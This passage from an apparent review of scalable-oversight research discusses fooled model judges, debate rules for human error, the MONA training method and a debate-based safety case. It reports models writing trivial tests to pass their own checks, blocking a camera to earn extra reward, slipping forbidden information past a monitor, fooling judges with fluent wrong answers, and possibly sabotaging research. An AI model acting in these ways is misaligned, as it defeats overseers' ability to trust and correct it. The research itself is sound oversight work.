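None of the 12 combinations raised accuracy by more than four points at any time in training. Training with known answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points, so the judge was limiting that model's improvement. The smaller model did not improve detectably with known answers either.

The fooled judges mostly accepted fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one, a model had to add up the pictures drawn by three people. It correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31, and the strongest Qwen judge accepted the solution. A critic could point out in one line that the total is 41.

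One comparison suggests that a larger size advantage over the model does not protect the judge. The 3-billion judge was about six times the size of the 0.5-billion model, and the 7-billion judge was about five times the size of the 1.5-billion model. Yet after about 26 steps, the 3-billion judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, while the 7-billion judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

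Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling correct from incorrect at the start were fooled less deeply in the end. The gap between judge and model had no clear relationship to how deeply the judge was fooled. But Wang warns that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model in training, so the study provides little evidence about much weaker judges. If the pattern holds for them too, improving the judge would help more than choosing one closer in ability to the model.

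### Errors that every verdict repeats

An average of eight verdicts, like a vote among copies of one model, can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The studies reviewed in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges' errors are systematic rather than random, and depend on things like the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. People make systematic errors too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites research in which even trained judges gave too much weight to the first figure they heard, saw past events as more predictable than they had been, and reasoned badly about statistics.

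In theories of debate, people's systematic errors remain a limit even with better debaters, because a debater can base her case on questions that people reliably get wrong.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions and nobody knows which. Bob challenges Alice's claim and may declare up to a share *ε* of the human answers unreliable, replacing them with any answers he chooses. If both debaters are powerful enough, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds whichever answers Bob replaces and whatever he replaces them with.

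In the debate about 99 papers, 66 support Alice's claim. If Bob may overrule 10% of the 99 verdicts, he can reverse nine. Alice still wins with the remaining 57, a majority, but she would have lost if only 50 papers had supported her.

It is hard to decide which set of questions Bob's share should be taken from. If he can overrule 1% of the verdicts on all the questions that people might face about papers in general, say 10,000 of them, he can reverse 100 verdicts, which is enough to cover all 99 in this debate. Alice then can't win even if every paper supports her. But if Bob can't overrule any verdicts, Alice could win with a false claim, because people who are right about 99% of papers in general might be wrong about all the papers in this debate.

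Developers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which they can observe. But debaters learn to bring questions that help them win, and those may be unusual ones on which people do badly. Irving says that developers have to make an assumption about people's error rate in either case.

Bob must also choose consistently which verdicts to overrule, and a complete list of them would be far too long to write down. Irving adapts cross-examination for this. A copy of Bob is saved before the debate. Given any question, it outputs whether it would overrule the human answer, and it is then reset to its saved state. The developers sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. However, the copy must have worked out a great deal in advance.

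When a commenter asked how to measure *ε* without knowing the right answers, Irving suggested giving teams of experts more time on some of the questions to see how often ordinary judges go wrong. Another option is to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, though he concedes that this isn't a great solution because usefulness rather than safety would determine the setting.

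Both the rule and its settings depend on facts about people that can't be derived mathematically. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, therefore call for a research program on human supervision that draws on the cognitive and social sciences. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would otherwise have happened, and the difficulty of verifying work without expertise. The program aims to strengthen the human judgments used in training so that they remain reliable when AI systems work beyond people's unaided expertise.

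Splitting up a task may not remove the hardest judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a specially constructed model is to whether a new AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that even when asked about it separately. If they misjudge it, every safety assessment that cites the experiment repeats the mistake, and treating those assessments as independent evidence would make people overconfident.

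## Whether approval by an AI-assisted overseer keeps process supervision safe

The models in the last section gained reward by fooling a judge within a single answer. A model that works on a project over many steps can also gain reward by using an early step to corrupt the evaluation of a later one. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove the incentive to do this, even when the overseer cannot tell that anything is wrong.

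### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*Multi-step reward hacking* means earning undeserved reward through two or more steps that only work together. Scoring each step does not prevent it, because developers often still train the system to maximize the sum of the scores over the whole task. The system can therefore learn to take a step because it raises the scores of later steps.

Let *r*ₜ be the reward for step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected value of

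*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … up to the last step,

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favors the action with the highest value of

*I*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

*I*ₜ is the immediate reward for the step. *A*ₜ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the whole task. She makes this estimate without observing what the step leads to. The target no longer includes later rewards, which makes the training short-sighted. The system can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve a step for what she expects it to achieve, but it learns only the plans whose steps look promising to her.

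Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system with this target has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but none to influence those for later steps. They don't claim that it will never hack over several steps. It could stumble on a hack whose first step looks good, or have bad aims from earlier training.

### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second, fixed copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the problem. The program's main reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers compared two training methods that used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the tests written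 before it. They trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and ran each method ten times.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, always with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It earned less measured reward than the cheating model but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

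A calculation with invented scores shows why the methods produced different results. The scores for the tests counted a tenth as much as the scores for the program. Suppose varied tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Over both steps, varied tests total 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and trivial ones 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so ordinary training favors the trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's score, which is 0.09 for varied tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favors the varied tests.

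If the two kinds of test had scored equally, MONA would have given the model no reason to prefer either, as Filan pointed out in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner thinks the copy that graded the tests also slightly favored varied ones, and said the team had not tried a grader that scored only correctness. He considers the grader a fair model of a person, who would also find ten identical tests odd. The overseer therefore has to rate trivial tests slightly lower, though she doesn't have to know what they will lead to.

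MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected output for each test. A penalty on long programs discouraged this.

The second experiment was about tampering with a sensor. A system moves around a grid of 16 squares and is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The system gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. For example, if the intended route takes 10 moves, it scores 0.90, and if the tampering route takes 25, it scores 1.75.

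To set the approval scores, the researchers built a reference player that pushes in only one box, and scored each move by how well that player would be expected to do afterwards. Blocking the camera brings the reference player no closer to its one box, so it earns no extra approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data that the MONA team released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tampered in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never tampered and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

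In a third experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model handling loan applications to slip forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA did not.

The camera result depends on an overseer who already knows the right behavior. The researchers relaxed this assumption by adding random errors to the approval and letting the system look several moves ahead. With no look-ahead, the errors made the system incompetent, and with too much it tampered, but Lindner recalls that something like 5 to 15 moves gave good behavior. He considers random errors fairly harmless. Systematic errors that favored the preparations for a hack would be worse, and nobody has tested MONA with those.

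### Restricting the system or widening what the overseer understands

Critiques, debate and amplification, which researchers group under the name *scalable oversight*, are meant to expand the range of strategies that human experts can understand. MONA keeps the system within the existing range. Farquhar and colleagues think all the oversight methods proposed so far work only up to a point, so a capable system would eventually find strategies that experts could not understand even with these methods.

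They also recommend combining MONA with better oversight, which might stop the single-step cheating that MONA doesn't. Lindner often imagines AI-assisted overseers giving the approval. Developers would then have to decide how much work counts as one step. He would choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from, and would test how well the assisted overseers judge steps of that length. On a research task, the overseers might judge an hour's work instead of a day's. If AI help made them as reliable on a day's work, the system could learn strategies that take a day to carry out, but it would also have a day in which to hide something.

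Assistance could also raise the endorsability ceiling. Under MONA, AlphaGo would probably not have learned move 37 from a strong amateur's approval. But Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move, and that commentators found it unusual without dismissing it. A top player might have approved it, and Lindner suggested that a team of experts debating it might have too. Lindner is optimistic partly because he can recognize his students' research proposals as excellent even when he would never have thought of them. Filan proposed testing the ceiling directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Repeating the experiment with an amateur who has AI help would measure how much the help raises the ceiling.

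### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Filan also described a kind of overseer under whom MONA fails. Suppose an AI system proposes an unusual corporate structure that will bring in large profits through something shady. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no reason to approve the proposal, and one who sees where they come from will reject it. An overseer who foresees the profits but not their source will approve it, and training will reinforce the first step of a multi-step hack.

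Lindner agreed but expected such overseers to be rare when a person imagines how a plan will unfold, because someone who can predict the result will usually see how it happens. He made an exception for prediction markets. Traders who spot the shady route have an incentive to bet on high profits but not to explain their bets, so the overseer sees only a high price.

An AI assistant can have the same effect as the market if it improves the overseer's forecasts more than her understanding. Before she had the assistant, she was protected from this effect because she didn't know what the profits would be.

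Multi-step hacking returns when approval depends on outcomes. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each step on the score that a frozen model achieved when it finished the task from there. The system being trained learned to word its output so that the frozen model would use the forbidden information, and the hacking returned.

### One proposed step and three assistants

Whether process supervision stays safe therefore depends on the kind of assistant the overseer uses. No study has compared the kinds directly, so the example below is invented and the analysis is ours.

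An AI system is choosing bolts for an airplane. The project succeeds if the bolts are light and pass a fatigue test, which a bolt fails if its recorded strain exceeds a limit. The system proposes recording the strain once a minute instead of ten times a second, to save storage. Dangerous spikes last about half a second, so the new schedule would catch a given spike about 1 time in 120. Lighter bolts that should fail would then pass, and training on the test results would reinforce the proposal. Under MONA, an engineer judging the proposal without help sees a small saving in storage and gives it a modest score, so training favors more useful proposals.

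Suppose she has an assistant that only explains and forecasts. It tells her that strain can spike within a second and that one reading a minute would miss most spikes. She checks this by keeping only one reading a minute from an old recording, and the spikes disappear. She rejects the proposal for a reason she understands, so Ought's reason for expecting safety still applies. Karnofsky's reason also applies, because no real-world consequence influenced her score.

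But if the assistant tells her only that 90% of designs will pass under the new schedule, compared with 60% now, she is likely to approve. Her approval still counts as process supervision because she gives it before the schedule is tried. Yet her scores now follow the test results about as closely as the forecasts do, and they would follow them more closely if the forecasts were more accurate.

An assistant trained on past outcomes gives her a score for the proposal without reasons. Suppose it learned from these records:

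| Recording schedule | Designs | Actually sound | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Once a minute | 100 | 60 | 90 |

The assistant has learned that recording once a minute raises the chance of passing by 30 percentage points, although it doesn't make the bolts stronger. If the engineer adopts the assistant's score, both reasons for expecting safety fail, because she doesn't understand why the step is good and the training signal now reflects consequences from earlier projects. If developers keep retraining the assistant on the latest results, they recreate ordinary reinforcement learning with a delay. Records of how the bolts lasted in service would show no advantage for the new schedule, but they take years to collect.

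Heath tested learned approval in the camera game by training two simple classifiers to predict, from sampled moves, whether an attempt would end in the intended behavior or in tampering. The difference between their predictions served as approval. In the best run, the system never tampered, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. This is weak evidence of safety because a system that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to tamper. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. The study has not been peer reviewed, and Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak for the system to learn anything from them.

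The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from correctly labeled examples, because a program can tell which attempts at the game involved tampering. But developers on the bolt project who don't know about the missed spikes would label the tampered tests as successes.

The last kind of assistant is a copy of the system that made the proposal. If the system proposed the new schedule because it knew that spikes would go unrecorded, the copy knows this too, whereas an outside assistant might not, even if it were more intelligent. Developers still have to get the copy to tell the engineer. If they reward it for objections that she can confirm, it has a reason to mention the spikes, and she can check them against the old recording, so both reasons for expecting safety hold.

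If the copy shares an aim that missing the spikes would serve, it may call the schedule sensible, and the engineer could not tell this from an honest opinion. Karnofsky's reason is also weaker if developers trained the model on outcomes in other tasks, because the copy may then favor the kinds of steps that led to rewarded outcomes there. If neither the system nor its copy has identified the spikes, the copy will not warn the engineer, but the proposal is also unlikely to stand out from the others.

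### Training toward steps that look good

AI assistance may keep process supervision safe because the first step of a multi-step hack has to score better than the alternatives when the system proposes it. Lindner expects such steps to look strange, so an overseer would score them lower even without knowing their purpose. An assistant that has not learned from outcomes gives the overseer no new reason to approve such steps, and it may help her catch cheating within a single step. In the camera game, MONA trained tampering out of a system that always tampered at the start.

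The case against is that the theorem about incentives does not remove the system's incentive to influence approval for its current step. Judge hacking therefore remains possible, and the assistant becomes a new target. Even if the engineer is hard to fool on her own, she may accept the verdict of an assistant that is more easily fooled.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes concedes that this kind of training teaches a system to oversell its proposals, and that careful audits would reduce this but not eliminate it. He considers overselling much less bad than manipulating auditors into helping the system escape. But a system that never seeks power could still oversell a bolt that later cracks.

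Byrnes is much less optimistic about aims that training instills by accident. A system that thinks for a long time before each proposal learns to plan ahead and predict how an audit will go, and he worries that these skills could serve other kinds of manipulation. He also expects the system to develop some preferences about the future. Auditors predict consequences reasonably well, so a system that wants certain long-term results will usually propose steps that score well, and training will strengthen those preferences. In an unfamiliar situation, the system might act on them before any audit could correct it. If AI help made auditors' forecasts more accurate, their scores would track real consequences more closely, which could make this problem worse.

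Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in them. They expect it to be useful when monitoring is no longer enough. They also warn against training a system on the verdicts of a weak monitor, because it may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

### A safety case built on debate

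A developer who wanted to rely on assisted approval would have to explain why it makes a particular system safe to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate and continue training it after deployment. The argument rests on four claims:

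1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Experiments partially support the first claim. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned to win, though partly through tricks such as length. Winning also doesn't show that a debater has found the best arguments available. Lechner and colleagues constructed an example in which a debater can get stuck on a weak one.

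The evidence for the second claim is too weak. Debate usually rewards honesty more than a single adviser does, but the false side still won 30% of the debates about COVID-19, which is far too often to conclude that a successful debater is mostly honest. Winning is even weaker evidence of honesty when the argument is obfuscated, and the newer debate rules have so far addressed obfuscation only in theory.

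The judging and training experiments do not test the third claim, because they end before deployment. Continued training could correct an agent that gradually became less honest, but it could not undo a single irreversible act, the kind of failure Byrnes describes.

The fourth claim is more about the setting than the agent. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's results is false and it produces 500 results. If other teams repeat every important experiment before anyone relies on it, the five false results may do little damage. But if one of the five is that a new model passed a safety test, and the company releases the model on that basis, that single error can do serious damage.

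Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it. They present the sketch mainly as a way to identify missing research.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. Developers tend to write them after building a system, to justify deploying it, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For an agent trained through debate, the industries' approach would mean looking for the judge's systematic errors before training, while developers can still change the judge.
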